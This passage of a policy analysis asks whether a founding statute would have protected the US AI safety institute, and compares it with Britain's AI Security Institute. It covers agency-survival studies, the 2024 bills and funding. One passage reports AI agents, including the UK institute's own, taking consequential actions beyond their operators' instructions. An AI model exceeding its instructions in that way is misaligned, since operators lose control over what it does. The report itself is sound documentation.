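| Department order | 172 | 12.1 | 49% | 0% |
| Reorganization plan | 30 | 18.6 | 87% | 10% |

Many of the agencies were still operating when the data ended in 1997, so the averages understate how long agencies last and are useful only for rough comparison. On average, statutory agencies lasted about five and a half years longer than agencies created by department order, the category closest to the US institute.

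The last row complicates the case for statutes, because agencies created by reorganization plan lasted slightly longer than statutory ones, although Congress had passed no act to create them. Until the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, presidents could often send Congress such a plan, which took effect unless Congress objected in time. Only 30 agencies were created this way, and most were important enough to have their own budget line. Even so, the figures suggest that an agency's size and Congress's willingness to accept it may matter as much as its legal form.

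A comparison of averages cannot separate these influences. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used a statistical model to estimate an agency's risk of termination in each year, given that it had survived so far. The data covered 426 agencies from 1946 to 1997, of which 251 had ended. Lewis reports this share as 62 percent, but the counts give 59 percent. After adjusting for size, war, unemployment and whether the agency was meant to be temporary, he found that statutory agencies were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman had found no such difference, but its sample left out many short-lived agencies.

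Lewis also found that an agency's yearly risk was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created, and about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. The US institute faced both conditions in 2025. Multiplying the estimates gives a body in that position about 3.3 times the risk of one facing neither condition, or about 1.6 times if it has a statute. The second figure assumes that a statute halves the risk under every president. Lewis did not test whether a statute protects an agency more or less under a president from a different party.

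In the 2004 article, Lewis estimated that a statute raised an agency's chance of surviving 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points. He also reported a gain of 20 to 30 points at 50 years, but that is hard to reconcile with his model, in which the printed coefficient for a statute implies a gap of at most about 14 points at any age. The larger figure may include the effect of other protections that often come with a statute.

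Agencies whose leaders had fixed terms, or whose boards had to include members of both parties, lasted longer even after Lewis accounted for the statute itself. Agencies run by boards without these features tended to have shorter lives than those run by a single administrator. All of these agencies operated before *Slaughter*, when Congress could still restrict the president's power to dismiss commissioners. A statute passed now may protect an agency less than the statutes in the sample did.

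### Whether the statute is the cause

Every comparison of how long agencies last with and without a statute has a selection problem. A popular agency is more likely to get a statute, and it would probably last longer even without one. Statutory agencies could therefore outlive the others even if statutes had no effect.

Howell and Lewis argue that a president whose proposed agency has broad support in Congress does better to seek a statute, because a statute would make the agency more durable. Presidents act alone more often when Congress is too divided to legislate. In their data, a shift from a fairly united Congress to a fairly divided one raised the probability that a new agency came from executive action by 10 or 18 percent, depending on how they measured division. Many of the resulting agencies had enough support to win funding each year but not enough to get through the full legislative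 process.

Selection can also make statutes look less effective than they are. Congress tends to protect an agency from the president when it expects him or his successors to oppose the agency's purpose, so some statutory agencies start with more powerful opponents than the average agency created by the executive.

Lewis tried to address this problem by adjusting for an agency's function and for political conditions when it was created, such as divided government and the size of the majority. The advantage of a statute remained, but he had no direct measure of an agency's support among the groups it served, which he acknowledged would have been the ideal control. The adjusted results make it less likely that selection explains the whole difference, but they don't show how much of it selection does explain.

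The US institute falls between the two groups. It had no statute, but committees in both chambers had approved bills that would have given it one, and Congress funded it under both presidents. It probably had more support than most agencies created by department order, so the average for those agencies may overstate how likely it was to be abolished.

### Survival and mission

None of these studies measures whether an agency kept its mission. Lewis excluded agencies that had only changed their names or moved to another department. The 2002 article counted an agency that kept some of its functions as terminated only if its name, location and function had all changed. The US institute changed its name and part of its mission but stayed at NIST, so it would probably count as a survivor. It might not have been in the data, because the sample left out research institutions and offices too small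 to appear in the *Manual*.

Lewis acknowledged this gap, writing that the termination rate might be higher still if it included agencies whose missions had changed fundamentally. But the rate can also overstate how much government work ends, because when the government closes an agency, it usually gives the work to another one. For example, the survival data don't show whether the government kept testing for biological weapons risks.

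The theory behind the 2004 article does concern what agencies do. Lewis argues that a protected agency produces policies closer to what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close it. But he had no valid measure of policy across hundreds of agencies, so he assumed this step and tested only whether agencies survived. His 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (Stanford University Press), explains why politicians design agencies to resist presidential control, which is a different question from whether an agency's work stays the same.

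Lewis mentions one result that bears more directly on mission, because it concerns an agency's direction rather than its survival. Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast found that new presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board in about two years on average by appointing members as seats became vacant, even though the board had a statute and its members had fixed terms. This suggests that a statute delays a determined president but does not stop him, though one board is a narrow basis for a general rule.

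"After Enactment" (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 instead of the agencies that ran them. It found that changes in the party makeup of Congress after a programme's creation strongly affected the programme's survival and size. A programme is a better guide to purpose than an agency's name, but it can keep its budget while officials change what they do with it. The study was also not designed to compare the effect of a statute with that of an executive decision.

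### The British studies

British evidence is a check on the American results, because a government with a majority in Parliament can usually change a statute much more easily than a president can. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008. They expected bodies to be at greater risk of termination when the governing party's views were further from those of the government that had created them, but they found no such effect.

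Greasley and Hanretty's explanation is that abolishing a respected body can damage a government's reputation. For example, investors may doubt a government's promises if it closes a regulator, and regulators were less likely than other bodies to close. Termination was more common under right-wing governments and when public debt was high. Non-ministerial departments, which have a statutory basis but no minister at their head, lasted longer than most other bodies, and so did executive public bodies with their own legal personality. But the researchers did not test the effect of a statute separately. Both types of body also tend to be larger and more expensive to close, and the researchers could not find reliable data on cost and staff to adjust for that.

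They defined termination more broadly than Lewis, to include mergers and reorganisations. They reasoned that any clear break in an organisation's identity, even a new name, can make outsiders reconsider what they believe about it. This definition is closer to the worry about the AI institutes, but it still counted a body as surviving if it kept its identity and lost part of its work. The Food Standards Agency, which Parliament had established by statute, lost responsibility for food labelling after the 2010 election and continued under the same name.

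*The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) studied a different group, the executive agencies that carry out work for British ministries. These are closer to the UK institute, which is part of a ministry, although as a directorate it would not have been in the sample. Using data from 1989 to 2012, the paper found that politics mattered more than performance in decisions to end an agency. Agencies that missed their targets were at no greater risk, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on annual government funding had some protection, which suggests that secure income can help a body survive even when its legal position is weak.

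## Testing the 2024 bills against what happened

Suppose Congress had attached one of the two bills to the annual defence bill in December 2024, and Biden had signed it. Everything else stays the same, so Trump takes over in January 2025, appoints Lutnick and has the same reasons to change the institute. How many of the later changes would the law have stopped?

The clauses quoted below come from the U.S. Congress texts of S. 4178, as the committee sent it to the Senate, and H.R. 9497, as introduced. An enacted law would probably have differed from both. The House committee amended H.R. 9497 before approving it, according to Tech Policy Press, and Obernolte was confident only that part of it would pass.

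In the table, "prevented" means that officials would have needed a new act of Congress to make the change lawfully. "Made costlier" means they could have made it without one, but only by neglecting a loosely worded duty, working around a clause or explaining themselves to a committee.

| Event | Closest clause | Under S. 4178 | Under H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's order, January 2025 | Both: NIST's head "shall establish" the body | Unaffected | Unaffected |
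| Lutnick rewrites the mission, June 2025 | S. 4178: "voluntary best practices"; H.R. 9497: "advance the measurement science" | Made costlier | Made costlier |
| Lutnick renames the institute, June 2025 | Both: a body "known as" a name that Congress chose | Prevented | Prevented |
| Staff leave, 2025 and 2026 | S. 4178: special hiring power "shall expire on December 30, 2035" | Unaffected | Unaffected |
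| The administration removes Burns, April 2026 | H.R. 9497: "The Under Secretary or appropriate designee" is director | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Officials halt publication, June 2026 | H.R. 9497: staff must "adhere to policies and procedures" on scientific integrity | Unaffected | Made costlier |
| Staff start reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | S. 4178: an institute "within the Institute", meaning NIST | Made costlier | Made costlier |
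| Funding stays flat, 2024 to 2026 | H.R. 9497: "$10,000,000 for fiscal year 2025" | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| The institute becomes CAISSI, autumn 2026 | Both: "known as" | Prevented | Prevented |

The only changes that either bill would have prevented are the two changes of name.

### The names

Under S. 4178, Lutnick could not have taken "safety" out of the institute's legal name. The bill also fixed the name of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium, so NIST could not have dropped "safety" from that name in 2026 either.

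H.R. 9497 would have put a different name into law, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. If it had passed, Congress would have removed "safety" from the name about six months before Lutnick did. The Future of Life Institute preferred the Senate's name because it matched those of similar bodies abroad, but that advantage would not have lasted long, since Britain renamed its own institute in February 2025.

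Officials can also call a body something other than its legal name. In September 2025 Trump told the Defense Department to use the name Department of War, although its name in statute stayed the same. Even if a statute had named the institute, Lutnick could have put a new name on its website and press releases.

Lutnick would also have had a more thorough way around the bills. Neither mentions the existing institute. Each would have required the head of NIST to establish a body, and the Senate bill's 90-day deadline would have expired in March 2025, under the new administration. NIST could have set up a small statutory institute to carry out the listed functions, then used its general powers to move its best testers and the agreements with companies to a separate centre, which Lutnick could have given any name and mission he liked. The committees might have called this evasion, but neither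 bill ruled it out.

### The mission

S. 4178 would have allowed most of what Lutnick told CAISI to do. Under the bill, the institute's mission was to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, which is close to the first duty on his list. The institute could assess systems using public or volunteered information, which covers both agreements with American developers and tests of Chinese models that anyone can download. The clause on security tools mentions flaws that "foreign adversaries" might exploit. Another section would have required NIST to encourage international bodies to adopt standards developed in the United States.

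Neither bill contains anything like Lutnick's instruction to oppose foreign regulation. But S. 4178 introduces its seven listed functions with the word "include," so he could have added others.

He would have had more trouble dropping a function. S. 4178 listed developing tools to detect and label AI-generated content as a function of the institute, but his 2025 statement did not mention the subject. If S. 4178 had passed and the institute had ignored this function, a congressional committee could have asked why. A court would probably not have ordered the work, because the clause does not specify a tool or date.

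H.R. 9497 set looser limits on the centre's work but stricter reporting rules. The centre's main purpose would have been to measure how secure and reliable AI systems are, and CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones would have counted as that. NIST's head would have had to send two committees a yearly report on the centre's budget, "goals, priorities, and metrics" within 90 days of the president's budget request. Trump sent Congress his request for fiscal year 2026 in May 2025, so the first report would have been due that summer, soon after Lutnick announced the new mission. NIST would have had to explain the new priorities in writing and show how much money went to them.

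The Future of Life Institute considered this stronger than the Senate bill's reporting requirements, which covered only the consortium and the testbeds. The testbed reports would have been of limited use for overseeing work on catastrophic risk. S. 4178 would have required NIST and the Department of Energy to judge the programme by how well it encouraged collaboration and the use of AI in the public and private sectors. The agencies could have reported success without saying whether the tests had found anything dangerous.

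### Testing and publication

Neither bill required anyone to test a model for catastrophic risks before release. S. 4178 gave developers "the opportunity to voluntarily test" their models, and H.R. 9497 stated that nothing in it required a company to share data.

S. 4178 would have softened the effect of Trump's revocation of the order in one respect, by keeping a list of testbed priorities in law, including chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. Those subjects, apart from nuclear weapons, were in CAISI's remit in 2025 only because Lutnick chose to list them. But the bill's priorities governed only which tests came first, and it set no minimum number of tests. NIST and the Department of Energy could have met the duty with a programme they were already running.

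S. 4178's publication rules might have helped the officials who stopped CAISI's reports. The bill would have required the institute to publish security tools and guidance, but not its assessments of models. Only the company and the institute could have seen material that the company deemed confidential. NIST could have released "aggregated, deidentified information" drawn from that material, but the Future of Life Institute warned that officials could read the undefined term "deidentified" as excluding a model's name and version number. A safety assessment without the model's name is of little use to a buyer or a legislator. Cairncross could have cited the statute when he told CAISI to stop reporting on unreleased American models. Reports on Chinese open-weight models would have remained lawful but optional.

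H.R. 9497 was better on this point because it had a clause on scientific integrity. The clause refers to policies that go back to the America COMPETES Act of 2007, which required the White House science office to write principles for openly exchanging federal scientists' results and preventing their suppression. Those principles already applied to agencies such as NIST, but the bill would have added confidential and anonymous ways for staff, outside researchers and the public to report violations at the centre. Under the bill, a CAISI tester could have complained in June 2026 that officials were suppressing findings. The officials had a national security argument, and the clause gave nobody the power to overrule them, but they would have had to deal with a complaint on file.

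The ban in H.R. 9497 on using a company's information to regulate it could have further reduced the institute's influence. If the Commerce Department had relied on CAISI's tests when it restricted Mythos and Fable, Anthropic could have argued that the restriction was unlawful, so the department's lawyers would have had good reason to keep CAISI's results out of the decision. The ban did have a sensible purpose, since companies share more when they do not expect regulators to use the information against them.

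### The director, the White House and the budget

Under H.R. 9497, Burns would have been the NIST head's "designee", and NIST could have replaced him as easily as it appointed him. S. 4178 did not specify who would lead the institute, and the Future of Life Institute thought this omission could hinder decisions, especially in the first year.

The House bill would also have made the situation after July 2026, when Raman ran both NIST and the institute, look normal, because it made the head of NIST the institute's director by default. Critics could not have complained of a vacancy. The arrangement did have one advantage, which was that the default director, unlike a designee, would have needed Senate confirmation to become head of NIST.

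Either bill would have given Commerce officials a reason to resist the White House's growing role. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October 2026 that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the institute jointly with him. Three of its senior officials would now move to the White House and report to the two men. H.R. 9497 would have put NIST's head or a designee in charge of the centre, and S. 4178 would have placed the institute inside NIST. A Commerce lawyer could have argued that neither bill allowed two White House officials to run the institute.

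That objection would have worked best against a formal transfer. Agencies often lend staff to the White House, and officials can take informal instructions that leave no document for a lawyer to examine. H.R. 9497 would even have given Kratsios's White House science office a legal role in setting up the centre, by requiring NIST's head to coordinate with the office's director.

Neither bill would have protected the institute's employees from dismissal, but both would have made it easier to hire replacements by extending NIST's special power to hire technical experts. That power was due to expire in 2027, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

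The bills would not have improved the institute's funding either. H.R. 9497 authorized only the $10 million that the institute already received, and only until 30 September 2025, about nine months after the imagined signing. S. 4178 authorized no sum for the institute and could have tightened its budget, because it required NIST to reimburse the Department of Energy for using the national laboratories' computers, testbeds and experts unless the government waived the charge. The institute would then have had to pay for classified tests for weapons risks from the same $10 million that covered salaries.

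If either bill had passed, the United States would have had a testing body with a fixed legal name that was harder to abolish. Officials could still have removed its director, stopped its reports on models and ignored its advice about Mythos, all lawfully or nearly so. These actions limited what the institute could achieve more than the new names did, and the 2024 bills barely addressed them.

### Patrons, recruits and objections

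Supporters of the bills could accept all of this and still think that passing one would have made a large difference. Their best argument is that a statute changes how legislators, job applicants and officials treat a body, even where no clause requires it.

Legislators who have worked on a law have a reason to defend it. Ted Budd, the first member of Congress known to have objected to the halt in publication, had amended S. 4178 in committee two years earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute. A founding statute would have given more members such a reason. Their committees would have received regular reports and could have questioned NIST's head about duties Congress had written into law.

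The House Science Committee lists Carnegie Mellon University, the Information Technology Industry Council (a trade association) and Scale AI among the endorsers of H.R. 9497. Scale later became the institute's partner on a chemistry benchmark. By August 2026, OpenAI, another endorser, had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to ABC News.

Budd and OpenAI spoke up for the institute even though it had no statute. The attempt to pass one may have been enough to win it supporters, or they may have cared about AI testing anyway. Their support had achieved little by November 2026, when the Associated Press still described publication as stopped. A statute would have helped them most if it had included a duty to publish, because Budd could then have demanded compliance instead of asking for a favour.

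Transformer suggests that codifying the institute would make it more stable and might therefore attract more talent, which is plausible but untested. Specialists who leave well-paid jobs at AI companies take a risk if a single official can close the office they are joining. S. 4178 would have reduced that risk, and its longer hiring power would have made them easier to appoint. It would have done much less to reassure candidates for director who had seen Burns lose the job in four days. A statute also did not protect the Department of Education's employees from mass dismissal.

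A statute also gives officials a legal ground for objecting to an order. This may be the most valuable of these effects, because most disputes inside a government never reach a judge. A NIST manager who can cite a section of the U.S. Code is in a stronger position than one who can only call an instruction unwise, and a cautious superior may drop the idea. But the manager still needs a clause that supports her. H.R. 9497 would have given her one on management and a weaker one on publication. The confidentiality clause in S. 4178 would have favoured her superior in a dispute about reports on unreleased models.

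These effects would probably have made several changes slower and more embarrassing, especially the move towards the White House. They seem less likely to have stopped an administration that was prepared to take two of the world's leading models off the market within days.

### Amending the law, or fixing a worse one

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress from January 2025, so Lutnick could also have asked them to change the statute. They had 53 seats in the Senate and would usually have needed seven more votes to pass an amendment. Democrats could have refused, or accepted a new name in exchange for a larger budget. Young had already offered to call the institute something else. If there had been a statute, the administration would at least have had to bargain over the changes that Lutnick made with a press release.

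A statute could also have made the administration less willing to use the institute. Lutnick kept the body he inherited and gave it more to do, perhaps because he could rename it and add competition with China to its work. If Congress had fixed the name and functions he disliked in law, he might have left the institute with a skeleton staff and given the testing to another agency. Nobody can know this, but the administration's freedom to change the institute may have helped it survive 2025.

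Other parts of S. 4178 would have been difficult to undo. Section 304, Cruz's addition on race and sex, had no end date. It gave the president a week to issue a directive banning guidance on preventing discriminatory AI, so Biden would have had to issue it during his last month in office. The ban would have been hard to reconcile with NIST's existing statutory duty to support guidelines on detecting bias. Democratic negotiators might well have removed the section before passage. If they had failed, a future commerce secretary could not have restored this work with a new mission statement, as is possible now.

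The bill would also have kept China out of the alliances on AI standards that NIST was to form, until the US trade representative found that China had met its commitments to the World Trade Organization. Budd proposed that restriction, and the Future of Life Institute objected that it could impede technical cooperation on safety when all the major AI powers needed to coordinate. A president who wanted to bring China into such an alliance to work on loss of control would have needed Congress to change the law.

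H.R. 9497 had the opposite problem, because its sunset clause would have ended the centre's statute in December 2030. Until then, opponents would have needed a new act to abolish the centre. Renewing the statute would have required supporters to pass another act, which opponents would only have had to block. If the renewal failed, NIST could have kept the centre open under its general powers, but the centre would again have depended on an executive decision.

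## The British promise of a statute, and growth without one

Like the US institute, the British one had no statute to protect it and soon came under a new governing party. But it gained money, staff and influence while the Trump administration sidelined the US institute. Labour ministers promised to give the British institute a statute but never did.

### Labour's promise

In February 2024, five months before the general election, Peter Kyle, the technology spokesman for Labour, then in opposition, told the BBC that his party would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code" for companies developing powerful AI, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. Companies would have had to give the government all their test data. They would also have had to tell it when they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests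 with independent oversight, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Labour's manifesto reduced this to a promise of binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Parliament could have imposed all of these duties on companies without changing the institute's legal position.

Labour won the election on 4 July. The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, followed two weeks later. In it, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but they announced no AI bill and did not say what one would require. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that bills on cybersecurity and digital information seemed to have taken priority.

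Kyle's plan for the institute emerged after he took office. Jackson (2025) reports in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* that he assured executives at Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta that the coming bill would focus on large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. The bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length body. In early 2025 the government responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations it had commissioned. According to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the institute to become a regulator, ministers used that response to promise the institute statutory status.

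By then the bill was already late. Anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would not publish it before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. This explanation is plausible because the bill would have regulated mainly American companies, and that June Lutnick made opposing foreign regulation one of CAISI's duties. However, the sources may have had their own reasons for blaming Washington.

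Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. Early in December she all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), which cites reporting by Politico. Ministers hoped to address AI harms through the Online Safety Act, and child sexual abuse material through an amendment to a crime bill. Neither measure would have given the institute a legal basis.

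The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills but no AI bill, an omission that Jones (2026) called notable in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, one of the bills would give a statutory footing to "sandboxes", in which regulators temporarily relax rules so that companies can test new products. The government was therefore willing to legislate for companies' experiments with AI, but it did not propose a statute for its own testing institute.

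### Where the promise stood in late 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer, who said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but no law forbids training such a model. Narayan's argument also doesn't apply to models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain.

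On 12 October Narayan sounded more willing, saying in a speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary." According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to deal with loss of control in essential services. It would also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses.

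Later that month ministers proposed a new clause for the bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is close to the compulsory code Kyle proposed in 2024. But a power to inspect companies would not by itself establish the institute in law or require it to test anything. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

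On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Their ten "critical gaps" included the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt a deployment. The government normally replies to such reports within two months.

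More than two years after the election, ministers were therefore seeking new powers over companies but had no bill to codify the institute.

### What the institute did in the meantime

The institute inherited the taskforce's £100 million and ministers' promise of steady funding to 2030. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and had announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it tests. By October 2026 it had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). That month the Treasury gave it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which probably covers several years.

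In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office gave a larger figure, saying that the autumn Budget had put another £500 million towards frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Most of this money was evidently for bodies other than the institute.

The institute continued to work on loss of control after its name changed. In July 2025, five months after Kyle's announcement, it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. In 2024, it had offered up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI's effects. The grants let the institute support university researchers it could not hire and pay for work that may take years to produce a usable result.

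The AI Security Institute's published research was also broader than Kyle suggested in his letter. The institute ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and published them in *Science*. Persuasion matters to national security because hostile governments run influence campaigns, but it also affects elections and public debate, which the founders had listed under societal impacts. The institute kept publishing comparisons of open-weight and closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

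Loss of control became a practical concern in the summer of 2026. In September Narayan told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators had not intended. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) lists incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself. The institute disclosed that its own agent had exceeded its instructions, and its minister told members, even though the institute had an obvious reason to keep quiet.

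In late November the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham asked them to publish the letter. He told senior members of Parliament that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little human involvement, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Five months earlier, American officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models. Neither institute had a legal duty to publish, so publication in each country depended on what the people in charge wanted.

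### Access and connections

The institute still tests models by agreement, for example under a research memorandum that it and Google DeepMind have since expanded. It used such access to find the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic listed in their safety documents in 2026.

The institute's access to models may depend on the US government as well as on the companies. In October the Cabinet Office said the institute was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The Trump administration had shown in June that it could use export controls to keep foreigners from using an American model. A British statute could require a company to hand over a model as a condition of selling it in Britain, but it could not override an American export ban.

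The institute had unusually close links within government. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. The National Cyber Security Centre, one of the partners Kyle had named, is part of GCHQ.

Burnham brought the institute closer still to the centre of government. In July 2026 he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among other ministries. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) specified that it would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That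 office also houses an AI Taskforce to direct the government's AI strategy. Ollie Ilott, who was the institute's director in its first year, heads the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. The institute therefore kept a link to the centre of government, but a weaker one than when its chief technology officer advised the prime minister full time.

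### Six times or eight times the budget

Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American institute's, while the Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ mainly because only Transformer counts half of the two-year modernization loan in the American figure.

| Source | US funding per year | Ratio | Implied UK funding per year |
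|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | About $15 million | Almost 6 | Almost $90 million |
| Associated Press | $10 million | About 8 | About $80 million |

The two ratios therefore imply similar British figures, and rounding or exchange rates could explain the remaining difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives a third ratio, roughly one-tenth, which would imply a British figure of about $100 million if it also used the $10 million appropriation.

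The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one, so Transformer's figures imply that it spends up to twice as much per employee, though some of that money goes to outside researchers as grants. All these ratios leave out testing elsewhere in government. Trump's order of June 2026 gave much of the American cyber work to the NSA and other agencies, so the United States may spend far more on testing AI than its institute's budget suggests.

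### Why the two institutes fared differently

The changes of government, in Britain in 2024 and the US in 2025, explain much of the difference between the two institutes. Labour had criticised Sunak's policy for relying on companies' promises, and wanted to make those promises compulsory. The Republicans had pledged to repeal the executive order that gave the US institute its purpose. Without a statute, both new governments were free to change their institutes, but Labour had no reason to weaken the British one.

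Cross-party support is a less convincing explanation than it seems, because both institutes had it. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded the British institute, Labour expanded it, and Henry de Zoete, one of its two directors in November 2026, had been Sunak's AI adviser. The US institute also had supporters in both parties, as the committee votes of 2024 showed. But the British supporters included the prime minister and the chancellor, who could give their institute money and attention without anyone else's agreement, while many of the American supporters were legislators, who could not make the White House listen to the US institute.

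Backing from the science ministry cannot be the main reason either, because the institute received its £120 million three months after the ministry ceased to exist in July 2026. By then the institute's important backers were the prime minister's office and the Treasury.

Recruitment helped the British institute. Leung had worked at OpenAI before she joined the British government, and nobody seems to have held it against her, whereas Burns reportedly lost his post because he had worked at Anthropic. But recruitment depends partly on political support, since specialists are more willing to join a body that seems likely to last. The US institute also had excellent technical staff, but this gave it little say over Mythos or GPT-5.6.

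The two governments also had different interests in AI companies. Most frontier developers are American, and even London-based Google DeepMind has an American owner. British ministers have little direct control over these companies, so a respected testing institute gives them influence. In 2024 an analyst quoted by GZERO Media expected Starmer to build on Sunak's work because AI governance had become Britain's "niche". In Washington, the companies are a national asset and a political force, so officials far more powerful than the institute's staff wanted to make decisions about them.

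In October OpenAI and Anthropic offered the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Ministers who depend on AI companies for such gifts, and for voluntary access to models, may hesitate to publicise a damaging test result. The institute has published unwelcome findings so far, but outsiders cannot know what it has left out.

The British institute is an imperfect control because it has never faced a government that wanted to shrink it. It also lost its work on bias through a minister's announcement, just as the US institute lost its work on labelling AI-generated content. But it kept its work on catastrophic risk under three prime ministers and after its ministry was abolished, so lacking a statute was clearly not enough to make an institute abandon that work.

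### What an act of Parliament would add

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally amend a statute without the opposition votes that an American president usually needs in the Senate. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024, so Kyle could probably have changed the mission of a statutory institute, though he would have needed Parliament's approval first.

The *Fire Brigades Union* case of 1995 shows how much force this requirement has. In 1988 Parliament enacted a scheme to compensate victims of violent crime, with payments based on what a court would have awarded. The act let the home secretary choose when the scheme would start. In 1994 the home secretary, Michael Howard, announced that he would not bring it into force, and set up a cheaper scheme of fixed payments under the Crown's non-statutory powers. The firefighters' union and others, whose members could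 be attacked at work, took him to court.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three to two that Howard had acted unlawfully, because he could not use executive powers to defeat a scheme that Parliament had enacted. Parliament had left the start date of the 1988 scheme to him, so the judges did not order him to start it, but he had to keep considering whether to do so.

Howard then went to Parliament, which within the year repealed the 1988 scheme and authorised fixed payments, with some extra compensation for lost earnings in more serious cases. Although the union had won in court, the government still got most of what it wanted. But the ruling forced ministers to defend the change in public, and victims got better terms than Howard had first offered.

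If an act required the institute to test models for loss of control, a minister could not lawfully replace that work with a programme on fraud by written statement. The minister could ask Parliament to amend the act, and members could then demand an explanation. The House of Lords, Parliament's second chamber, can delay most bills by about a year. As in the United States, a vague duty to "research AI risks" would give much less protection.

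An act would probably not have kept the institute in its original ministry. British statutes usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", which legally means any minister of that rank, so a prime minister can often move the work between departments. Burnham could probably have reorganised the directorate much as he did even if it had been statutory.

If ministers support an institute, an act would help it most by granting the power to obtain models and information, because ministers cannot create that power on their own authority.

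### The cost of independence

Kyle's plan combined a statute with arm's-length status, but either is possible without the other. Parliament could require a minister to maintain a testing programme and publish its results while leaving the staff inside the ministry. Moving them out could reduce the influence that distinguishes the institute from its American counterpart.

Much of that influence comes from being close to the people who make decisions. Leung could brief the prime minister as his own adviser. A director of an arm's-length body would more often have to write to a minister and wait, and might have to negotiate for intelligence that colleagues inside government already share. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes a comparable case. The Government Digital Service, which modernised public services online, succeeded early on because the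 Cabinet Office could push reluctant ministries into cooperating. Burnham has now moved it to the culture ministry, which Ball describes as traditionally a "minnow" with little political clout.

Setting up a new body would also disrupt the work. After Burnham's reorganisation, one consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October, because officials were still finding out who they worked for. An institute that had to appoint a board and transfer its contracts could lose months while companies kept releasing models.

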